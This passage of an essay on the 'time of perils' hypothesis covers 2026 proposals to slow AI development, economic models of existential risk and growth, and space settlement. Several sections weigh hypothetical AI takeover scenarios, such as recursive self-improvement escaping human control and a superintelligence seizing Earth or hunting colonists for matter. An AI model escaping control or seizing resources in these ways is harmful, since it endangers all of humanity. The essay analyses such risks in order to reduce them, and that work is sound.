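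Patience gives a government a strong reason to make sacrifices for survival only if it already believes that the danger can end. On Thorstad's Simple Model, if risk stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth only 5v, where v is the value a government would count if it looked no further than 2100. If risk drops to 0.01% after this century, survival is worth 10,000v.

### Slowing AI in 2026

Governments and AI companies now have an opportunity to show the kind of restraint Ord has in mind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could push AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support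 an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing progress. Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed.

Here, the people closest to the problem describe a lack of unity. They asked for less than a slowdown. If the effort succeeded, governments would be able to slow AI development but would still have to decide to do so.

The United States and China took a first step in September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' statements, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They promised another exchange by November, but neither statement limits what either country may build.

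An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, much as the nuclear hotline was meant to. That would lower risk somewhat during the perilous period but do little to end it.

Amodei's proposals go further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation built on five principles:

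- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and auditing;
- evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside the companies;
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding;
- government would help to set the pace of the most advanced development, with the power to block training or releases.

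Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), reported that this delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The newspaper attributed the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. It added that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving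 nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic is therefore speeding up even though it argues more publicly than any other company for slowing down, as the signatories of the July statement would have predicted.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that a large company with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

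The danger Sacks identifies is real, and a badly written law could bring it about. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk. The waiting period would apply to frontier models, not to the small custom models that worry Sacks. Small models also raise a problem that he does not pursue, because if dangerous abilities eventually spread to models that anyone can download and alter, rules for the largest companies will only have delayed the danger.

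Other critics think the companies have too much freedom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. This objection is stronger against the voluntary accord than against legislation with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but argues that Amodei has not backed up his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, companies could follow every rule in the plan and still build something they cannot control.

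Congress had passed none of this by the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. If it passed all of it, the law could make the development of advanced AI less dangerous, but it would not apply to Chinese developers, and a later Congress could repeal it. The law would do nothing about nuclear war, and would affect engineered pandemics only where an attacker needed help from AI.

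VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. This approach might last longer because it ties progress to evidence of safety instead of a number of days. But every country able to build such systems would have to keep to the limits for as long as the danger lasted. Whether AI systems could enforce an agreement for that long is a separate question.

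### Wisdom as a way to buy time

Ord's position is much easier to defend if humanity only has to rely on wisdom until something else makes it safe. People would then need to be careful for a few decades, until they had, for example, aligned AI that could deal with the remaining dangers. They would not need to hold risk at one in a million for a million centuries.

Thorstad's factor of twenty would cut a 20% risk to 1%. That is far too high for a permanent level, but if only one century is dangerous, the cut would be excellent because it would raise humanity's chance of getting through from 80% to 99%.

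The 2026 proposals also look better by this standard. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how more powerful ones might go wrong. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point at which humans can no longer stop it. Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation would then add 84 days in all, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of what he says would help. The true gain would be smaller,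 because companies could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

A fixed wait also slows development most when development is fastest. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 90-day wait limits a company to about four generations a year, however quickly it can train them. A 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit.

The other risks continue during a delay. If Ord's 7% for risks other than AI is spread evenly over the century, two years of delay add about 0.14 percentage points of risk. The delay would still reduce total risk if it cut his 10% risk from AI by more than about a seventieth. That should be easy to achieve, provided that the delay does not simply let a less careful developer take the lead. To address that worry, Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Häggström argues that a company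 on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

So the case for buying time can succeed even if Thorstad is right that wisdom will never make humanity permanently safe. But the value of wisdom then depends on whatever is supposed to keep humanity safe afterwards, and on how much that would reduce the risks that do not come from AI.

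## Risk falls because rich societies buy safety

Economic theory suggests that even self-interested voters might keep paying for safety after the risk has become small. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they will give up more of it to stay alive. If this continued for long enough, existential risk would fall to almost nothing without anyone needing to grow wiser or care about distant generations. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

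### Aschenbrenner's model

Some economists think that countries foul their air and water as they industrialise, but past a certain income clean up faster than they pollute. Environmental damage therefore rises with income and then falls, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built a model in which existential risk follows a similar curve. Thorstad discusses the 2020 revision of the paper.

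The economy in the model has two sectors, one producing consumption goods and the other producing safety:

C = A^α × L_C

H = B^α × L_H

C is the output of consumption goods, A is the level of consumption technology, and L_C is the number of people producing those goods. H, B and L_H are the corresponding quantities for safety goods, which are anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as pollution controls, arms treaties, and laboratory equipment that keeps pathogens from escaping. The constant α sets how strongly technology raises output. Society also divides its scientists between improving A and improving B.

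The yearly risk of catastrophe rises with consumption and falls with safety output:

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ, ε and β are constants. Suppose ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety output both double, risk rises by about 7%, because 2^0.4 × 2^(−0.3) is about 1.07. If consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, risk falls by about 13%, because 2^0.4 × 4^(−0.3) is about 0.87. With these values, risk falls only if safety output grows more than a third faster than consumption.

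If a society always kept the same share of its workers and scientists in safety, both outputs would grow at the same rate. Growth alone would then drive risk towards zero if β were larger than ε, but would raise it without limit if ε were larger.

People can change those shares, however. How far they want to depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's. If γ is 2, it adds half as much for someone who is twice as rich. When γ is above 1, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to consuming more as people get richer, so the best policy gradually moves workers and scientists into safety work. Aschenbrenner shows that this happens even if people are impatient and selfish.

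This shift produces the curve. While people are fairly poor, they spend little on safety, and risk grows with the economy. Later, safety output grows faster than consumption, and risk begins to fall. Thorstad notes that risk may rise for several centuries before it starts to fall.

Long survival requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough that its sum over all future time stays finite. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can happen if γ is high enough and ε is not much larger than β. But if consumption raises risk far more than safety spending lowers it, and research yields less and less, no way of allocating workers and scientists can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

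### Does technology drive the risk?

Thorstad objects that consumption is the wrong cause. Consumption does drive climate risk, since people burn fuel to make and use goods, but pessimists attribute most existential risk to AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. He adds that Aschenbrenner's results would not automatically carry over if technology replaced consumption in the risk equation, because the proofs concern the outputs of production, and technology is an input that serves both sectors.

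In Aschenbrenner's defence, a dangerous design harms nobody until someone builds it, and he counted more powerful AI and more hazardous biotechnology among the things that higher consumption brings. Linking risk to consumption is reasonable for an AI system that hundreds of millions of customers use, but much less so for a pathogen that a few people make in one laboratory, because it would be a negligible fraction of the world's output.

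Aschenbrenner and the Oxford economist Philip Trammell later replaced the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite Thorstad's criticism of the old version and say they believe the new one is robust to it. Here A is the overall level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. Society chooses a fraction x, between 0 and 1, of that maximum. Then

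consumption = A × x

risk = δ × A^a × x^b

where a and b are positive constants. Better technology now raises risk directly. A lower x stands for everything that society gives up for safety, including the benefits of technologies it bans and the money it spends on detecting pandemics. In the authors' main example, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people keep the same x, risk doubles. If they instead halve x, so that consumption stays where it was, risk falls by half.

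Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that under the best policy, risk still rises and then falls, and that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. This answers Thorstad's objection that the model treats consumption as the source of risk.

However, the new model also depends on b being larger than a, which means that a society could always reduce risk by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If b is no larger than a, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger because survival would otherwise be hopeless. That is a sensible reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that b is larger in the real world. The assumption seems plausible for carbon emissions, where a country can pay for cleaner energy. It is harder to believe for engineered pathogens, because a society could give up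 half its income and still miss the one group that ignores the rules.

### How long the fall would take

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows at 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and the present risk is about 0.1% a year. Risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

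Risk falls slowly. Under the best policy, society gives up consumption until the welfare lost from a further 1% cut equals the value of the extra safety. In the long run, this makes risk inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power γ − 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, with their values for a and b, imply the following times for risk to fall from 20% per century to 0.01%, counting from when it begins to fall. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses growth of 10% a year for a world with very capable AI.

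| γ | Rise in consumption needed | Time if technology grows 2% a year | Time if it grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 million-fold | about 1,900 years | about 380 years |
| 2 | 2,000-fold | about 1,140 years | about 230 years |
| 3 | 45-fold | about 760 years | about 150 years |

At ordinary growth rates, wealth would take many centuries to make humanity safe. Even with the explosive growth some people expect from AI, it would take more than a century.

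This delay does less damage than it would in Thorstad's own model, because risk on the curve falls continuously, while in his model it stays at 20% until the perilous period ends. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, risk drops by about a third each century, so a 20% risk becomes 14% in the next century and 9.5% in the one after. Humanity would have about a 51% chance of surviving every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise that chance by about 1.3 percentage points, which is a large gain if survival means a practically endless future.

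But the future is endless only if growth never stops, because risk keeps falling only as people keep getting richer. Ten centuries of growth at 2% would make technology about 500 million times as productive as it is now. If growth then stopped, risk would settle at about 0.4% per century, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 3v.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the case where growth continues but slows. If technology improves in proportion to time raised to the power k, survival requires k to exceed 5 when γ is 1.5, 3 when γ is 2, and 2 when γ is 3. A civilisation that grew only by spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed would have a k of 3. It could therefore achieve lasting safety if γ were 3, but not if γ were 1.5 or 2. Macroeconomists typically use a γ of 2 or less.

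### When safety research is dangerous

Thorstad uses the example of asteroids to challenge the idea that a society can always buy more safety. Extra workers could stockpile food, but full protection against a large asteroid would require a way to deflect it. The same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth, and Ord and others think military and mining uses would make this more likely than a natural impact. Moving labour into safety would then do little to reduce the risk, and moving research into safety could increase it.

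The example is less damaging to the later model, in which a society can also make itself safer by forgoing a technology. All natural risks together also make up only a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. The same problem matters more for AI, where the systems that could most speed up safety research may be the ones people fear.

Inventing a technology may also be more dangerous than having it. If so, each invention adds risk, and growth brings more inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that risk can still rise and then fall under the best policy, if safety measures are powerful enough to outweigh the growing danger of new inventions. But they no longer find that faster growth is always safer.

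Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about the speed of growth could seem to count against slowing AI. When the danger comes from technologies that already exist, faster growth shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises risk in the short run but adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of long-term survival. Permanent stagnation would eventually make catastrophe certain, because the existing danger would never go away. The newest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

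*Strategy*, a business commentary by 2PM (2026), takes this as a case against pausing and tells executives that risk "is outrun", which goes well beyond the result. According to a passage it quotes from the new version, faster growth increases the danger from invention if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. In the models, all technology also speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well work better than changing the pace of everything. Holding back AI for a year or two while other research continues is a selective delay of this kind.

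### What an optimising society would accept

Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. They can switch it off at any time, which ends both the extra growth and the danger. Jones asks how long they should leave it on.

He answers by comparing the value of life with the benefits of growth. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He concludes that people should use the AI until that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk in this example.

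| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, growth divided by risk is only five. The value of life already exceeds five, so people should never turn the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

A society with a γ of 2 becomes careful within five years in Jones's model, but would need centuries to become safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The timescales differ because Jones's society can end the danger in a day by giving up further growth, while the other society has to live with the dangerous technologies it has already developed. Wealth could therefore end the danger from AI quickly if people could still turn the systems off and nobody else would turn them back on.

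Jones found an important exception to this caution. AI might also help people live longer, and extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years but would live another 80 if AI succeeded. If they cared only about their own expected years of life, they would accept any risk of extinction below 50%. So even a society that perfectly followed the interests of people alive today might take a risk that is terrible for humanity's long-term prospects and that a pessimist would want it to refuse.

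In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. In his main case, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third.

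The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, ten years of such spending would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. In his draft, Jones seems to weigh only one of the ten years of lost consumption against the benefit. If all ten years are counted, the optimal spending under his equations is zero for a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk. Ord also puts the risk from AI at 10%, but over a century.

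Very large spending can still make sense for a pessimist. But under Jones's assumptions, it removes only a third of the risk, far less than the hypothesis requires. The main obstacle would be the half of the risk that money cannot remove.

Much cheaper measures may also be worth taking when the risk is low. Jones's formula does not include especially cheap first steps, but governments can often begin with simple precautions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to the distant future.

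### Clancy's break-even point

Some evidence suggests that rich societies do turn towards safety. Matt Clancy of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy collects several trends in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). Health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and research on alternative energy has expanded. Clancy calls this evidence correlational. Much of it also concerns benefits to the buyer, such as medical treatment. It shows that richer people pay more to protect themselves, but is weaker evidence that they will pay to protect everyone.

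Clancy mainly asks whether faster science does more good than harm. He assumes that a time of perils will begin when advances in biology let more people engineer deadly viruses, and he leaves out the risk from AI. The ordinary benefits of science are large. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

If no disaster could end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of the world's population each year. That is about 12 million people a year at today's population, more than the roughly 7 million Covid deaths recorded worldwide in total. Clancy compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them specialists and half superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting near-term events). Both groups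 expected far fewer deaths.

The result changes once extinction is possible. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, speeding up science is a mistake on the specialists' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Even Thorstad's Simple Model values the future at four centuries when risk is 20%, so this conclusion does not depend on the time of perils hypothesis. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, only an enormously valuable future would justify holding science back. Someone who accepts those figures and still opposes faster science would probably need to believe that risk will eventually fall very low.

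Clancy assumes a time of perils to calculate the harm it would do, so his study gives little support to the claim that the danger will end. He does discuss the possibility that science will eventually reduce the danger, which would be a reason to get through the dangerous years faster.

### Who buys safety for everyone?

The models of Aschenbrenner, Trammell and Jones describe what a society should do if one sensible decision-maker acted for everyone. Thorstad objects that real societies do not work like this, because safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good. Countries benefit from it even if they pay nothing, so each would rather leave the cost to others. Separate countries may therefore fail to buy a safeguard that a united world would pay for. Thorstad adds that common errors of judgement hold spending down.

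Spending so far suggests that societies buy too little safety. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation and money spent mainly on preventing smaller disasters. Even so, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount for AI was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

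Growing richer would not necessarily solve this problem. A comment on Aschenbrenner's first draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they already consume. Wealth makes a country more willing to give up luxuries for safety, but it may also make the country more willing to pay for a dangerous technology that it believes protects it from a rival.

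AI companies face the same problem. A company that slows down takes the whole loss from falling behind, while people outside it get nearly all the benefit. Jones described the result to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it races too. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for help with slowing down described the same pressure.

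A model of optimal behaviour therefore cannot predict what these companies will do. It can show how far their conduct departs from what the public would want, and what a government would have to change. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the money on safety research, or controlling advanced AI through international agreements, as countries have done with nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result holds only to the extent that policy does, or eventually will, balance consumption and safety correctly. If governments forced developers to take account of the harm they might do to everyone, growing wealth could begin to lower risk as the models describe.

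A single decision-maker is a poor stand-in for many separate developers. Jones's results imply that people who are poorer, or who value extra consumption more, will accept much greater risks. If anyone can build a dangerous system, the risk depends on the least cautious person able to do so, and a rise in average income may not make that person more cautious. Jones asked Gilson whether anyone could make sure that nobody pushed the red button if eight billion people had access to it.

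## Risk falls because humanity settles space

One reckless person might be able to destroy humanity today because everyone lives on a single planet. If people lived on many worlds, each able to support itself, killing everyone would require a separate disaster on each.

Sagan drew this conclusion immediately after introducing the time of perils, in a passage that Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. He writes that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" simply to stay alive. Parfit also hoped that settling space would help humanity survive, and Elon Musk gives this as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends the idea at length in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and that one system is always more fragile than several.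 He accepts that refuges and food stores on Earth could help humanity last longer, but without extensive space technology, he expects a natural cataclysm to wipe it out long before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Safety in numbers

Suppose that each settlement has a 20% chance of destruction per century, the risk pessimists assign to Earth, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. The chance of losing all n settlements in the same century is then 0.2^n. That is 4% for two settlements, 0.0064% for six, and about one in two million for nine, which meets Ord's one-in-a-million standard.

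This works only if the survivors resettle the worlds that are lost. If they don't, the chance that any of the nine settlements remains is 64% after ten centuries, 10% after twenty and about one in 8,000 after fifty.

Humanity's chances are far better if settlements multiply. Suppose every settlement that survives a century founds one more. Let q be the probability that a world and all the settlements descended from it eventually die out. Either the world perishes in its first century, with probability 0.2, or there are then two worlds and both lines must die out. So q = 0.2 + 0.8q², which gives a q of 25%. Starting from Earth alone, humanity would have a 75% chance of lasting as long as settlements could go on multiplying, even though no single world became safer. Growing wisdom and growing wealth, by contrast, reduce risk only if people become more careful.

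But all these figures assume that the settlements' risks are independent. Suppose one percentage point of the 20% comes from causes that strike every settlement at once. Then the risk stays at 1% per century or higher however many settlements there are, which is far too high for lasting safety. Settlement could lower the risk to 0.01% only if shared causes made up no more than one part in 2,000 of the present risk.

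### What could still reach Mars

Thorstad replies that the worst dangers would threaten people on other planets as well as on Earth. Settling nearby planets would greatly reduce the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, a PhD student, says a second planet would also remove the threats from nuclear war and runaway changes to the atmosphere. Even if settlement eliminated all natural, nuclear and climate risk, Ord's estimate of total risk would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.5%. Stone also notes that almost none of these disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars, which suggests that shelters on Earth could provide much of the same protection.

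Natural risk would matter more if the other dangers were gone. At one in 10,000 per century, it would limit humanity to about 10,000 centuries on average, a hundredth of what Ord hopes for. Settling space could therefore multiply the value of a future already safe from human-made threats, though asteroid defences might reduce some of the natural risk without it.

Most of Ord's estimate comes from AI and engineered pathogens. Thorstad asks whether a superintelligence that had taken over all life on Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also asks whether people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would fail to get it to another planet.

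His point about pathogens is the weaker of the two. The journey to Mars takes more than six months with present rockets, long enough for most infections to become apparent, and settlers would live behind airlocks. So a pathogen that accidentally escaped from a laboratory would probably never reach Mars. Attackers might still succeed with one that went undetected for years.

His argument is stronger for AI. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and Ćirković himself calls delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System "rather trivial". If settlement removed every danger except unaligned AI, Ord's estimate of existential risk this century would still be 10%.

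### Settlements that cut themselves off

Ord thinks that unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Matthew Rendall doubts this in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), because a hostile program sent by radio needs somebody to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape this danger, and would work hard to prevent contact. They might have their own superintelligent AI to help. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to succeed for humanity to survive.

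If each settlement had a 10% chance of shutting out a hostile AI, ten settlements would have a 65% chance that at least one did. That would cut Ord's 10% risk estimate to about 3.5%. Cutting it to 0.01% would take 66 settlements. These figures are too optimistic, because an AI that had broken one settlement's defences would probably know how to break the next.

In the comments on Rendall's essay, titotal points out that an AI bent on killing the settlers would not need a receiver. It could send machines, which travel more easily than people, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answers that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that distance favours the defender. But titotal replies that an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have the same reason to take a colony on Pluto as a remote island on Earth. An AI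 with no interest in hermits might spare the islanders too, in which case some people would survive without leaving Earth. Isolation within the Solar System therefore adds little protection against AI.

Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up or lose modern technology and still survive for a long time. Another commenter, Kai Williams, objects that people could not live on other planets without technology at least as advanced as today's. Early settlements might also depend on Earth for manufactured goods, which would make it hard to break off contact. A third commenter, Arepo, replies that a colony need not be fully independent to be useful. It could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back. This reply works well for disasters that pass, but not for a hostile AI that stays in control of Earth.

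### When distance would begin to protect

Ćirković argues that settling other star systems would protect humanity better than settling only our own, because a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another system. Thorstad accepts this argument but says that such a civilisation is many millennia away. If risk stayed at 20% per century until then, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

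The first steps might come much sooner. Stone cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that give a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, with a one-in-four chance of launch by 2116 and a one-in-four chance of launch after 2500. If that mission carried settlers and left in 2248 at a tenth of the speed of light, it would reach the nearest star in the 2290s. Humanity would have about a 51% chance of surviving three centuries at 20% risk per century. If risk then fell to 0.01% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 128v on Thorstad's formula. But a single new colony would not lower risk that far, and the first mission may well carry no people.

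AI could bring these dates forward, though ships still could not travel faster than light. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century's technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that humanity could be ready within decades to send self-replicating probes throughout the reachable universe. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to build, even with very capable AI.

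If settlement comes quickly because of advanced AI, then AI comes first, and humanity must survive its arrival while nearly everyone still lives on Earth. Settlement could reduce only the risks that came afterwards. If AI is a danger that humanity faces just once, the remaining risk on Ord's figures is about 7% per century, and four fully independent settlements would reduce it to about 0.002%. In a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), Arepo goes further, claiming that once civilisation has spread to several star systems and can keep spreading, the chance of its complete destruction quickly becomes indistinguishable from zero. Arepo considers this "security in numbers" a stronger reason to expect safety than the hope that AI will provide it.

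Rendall is more cautious. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to his first essay, he gives a 5 or 10% probability that anything will secure humanity's long-term survival, whether settlement, a benevolent superintelligence or something unforeseen. He calls this a subjective judgement.

### Weapons and rivalry

Some critics think settlement would make humanity less safe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that states would compete for territory in space as they have on Earth, but with far more destructive weapons. According to The Space Review, he puts settlement in the same category of threat as nuclear war and concludes that humanity should not attempt it for at least several centuries, if ever. Rendall quotes his description of the settled Solar System as "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile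 Torres) expects the settlers' descendants to evolve into separate species that live in permanent fear of one another and are too far apart for any common government to keep the peace.

Ćirković replies that war between stars would rarely be worth fighting. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, and anyone looking for resources could go to one of billions of undefended stars. People will also grow more diverse if they stay on Earth, where their enemies are much closer.

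This is a good answer to Torres but only a partial answer to Deudney, whose fears largely concern the Solar System. He thinks giant lasers could strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth, though he accepts that greater distances would prevent such sudden attacks. Settlers who mined asteroids would also learn to steer them. Humanity would have to live through this stage before reaching the stars, so settlement could raise risk before lowering it. If rivalry between planets raised the risk per century from 20% to 22%, the chance of surviving three centuries would fall from 51% to 47%.

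### Dangers that spread between stars

Even a civilisation spread over many stars might not be permanently safe. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, so he dismisses the idea of a weapon that destroys galaxies. Stone worries about dangers that would not need that much energy because they would spread by themselves. One is a machine that copies itself, travels from star to star and destroys any civilisation it finds. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being physically possible, while Ćirković regards the whole question as speculation.

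If any settlement could start such a catastrophe, more settlements would make one more likely. Suppose again that each settlement has a 20% chance per century of perishing alone, and also a one-in-a-million chance of starting something that destroys them all.

| Settlements | Chance per century that all perish separately | Chance per century that one of them destroys all | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
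| 1 | 20% | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0003% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 0.0009% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

With these numbers, humanity is safest with nine settlements. Stone concludes that a galactic civilisation would almost certainly destroy itself eventually. This assumes that the chance of catastrophe per settlement never falls towards zero, and that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has begun. Nobody could stop vacuum decay, but settlements in distant systems might have time to prepare for hostile machines.

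A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape one another's disasters forever. Speed alone would not achieve this, because anything that spreads at the speed of light would eventually catch a slower probe. The expansion of the universe could carry some settlements out of one another's reach, but only after billions of years.

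Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have designed a government that could follow settlers anywhere, detect every dangerous project and stop it. He admits that this proposal sounds authoritarian and that such a government would more or less be God. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he returns to possible solutions and calls the problem the Vulnerable Universe hypothesis, a name he takes from Bentham's Bulldog.

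Space settlement is therefore unlikely to end the time of perils. Settlements far enough away to offer protection are probably centuries off at best, and nearby colonies would do little to reduce the risk from AI. Settlement could do more for a civilisation that had already survived the arrival of advanced AI, by protecting it from local disasters as long as new settlements replaced lost ones. But that protection would last for millions of years only if dangers that spread between stars were impossible, or if something could prevent every settlement from creating them.

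## Risk falls because one aligned superintelligence takes charge

Stone imagines a government that could follow settlers anywhere and stop every dangerous project. This resembles Bostrom's singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies lay within its reach.

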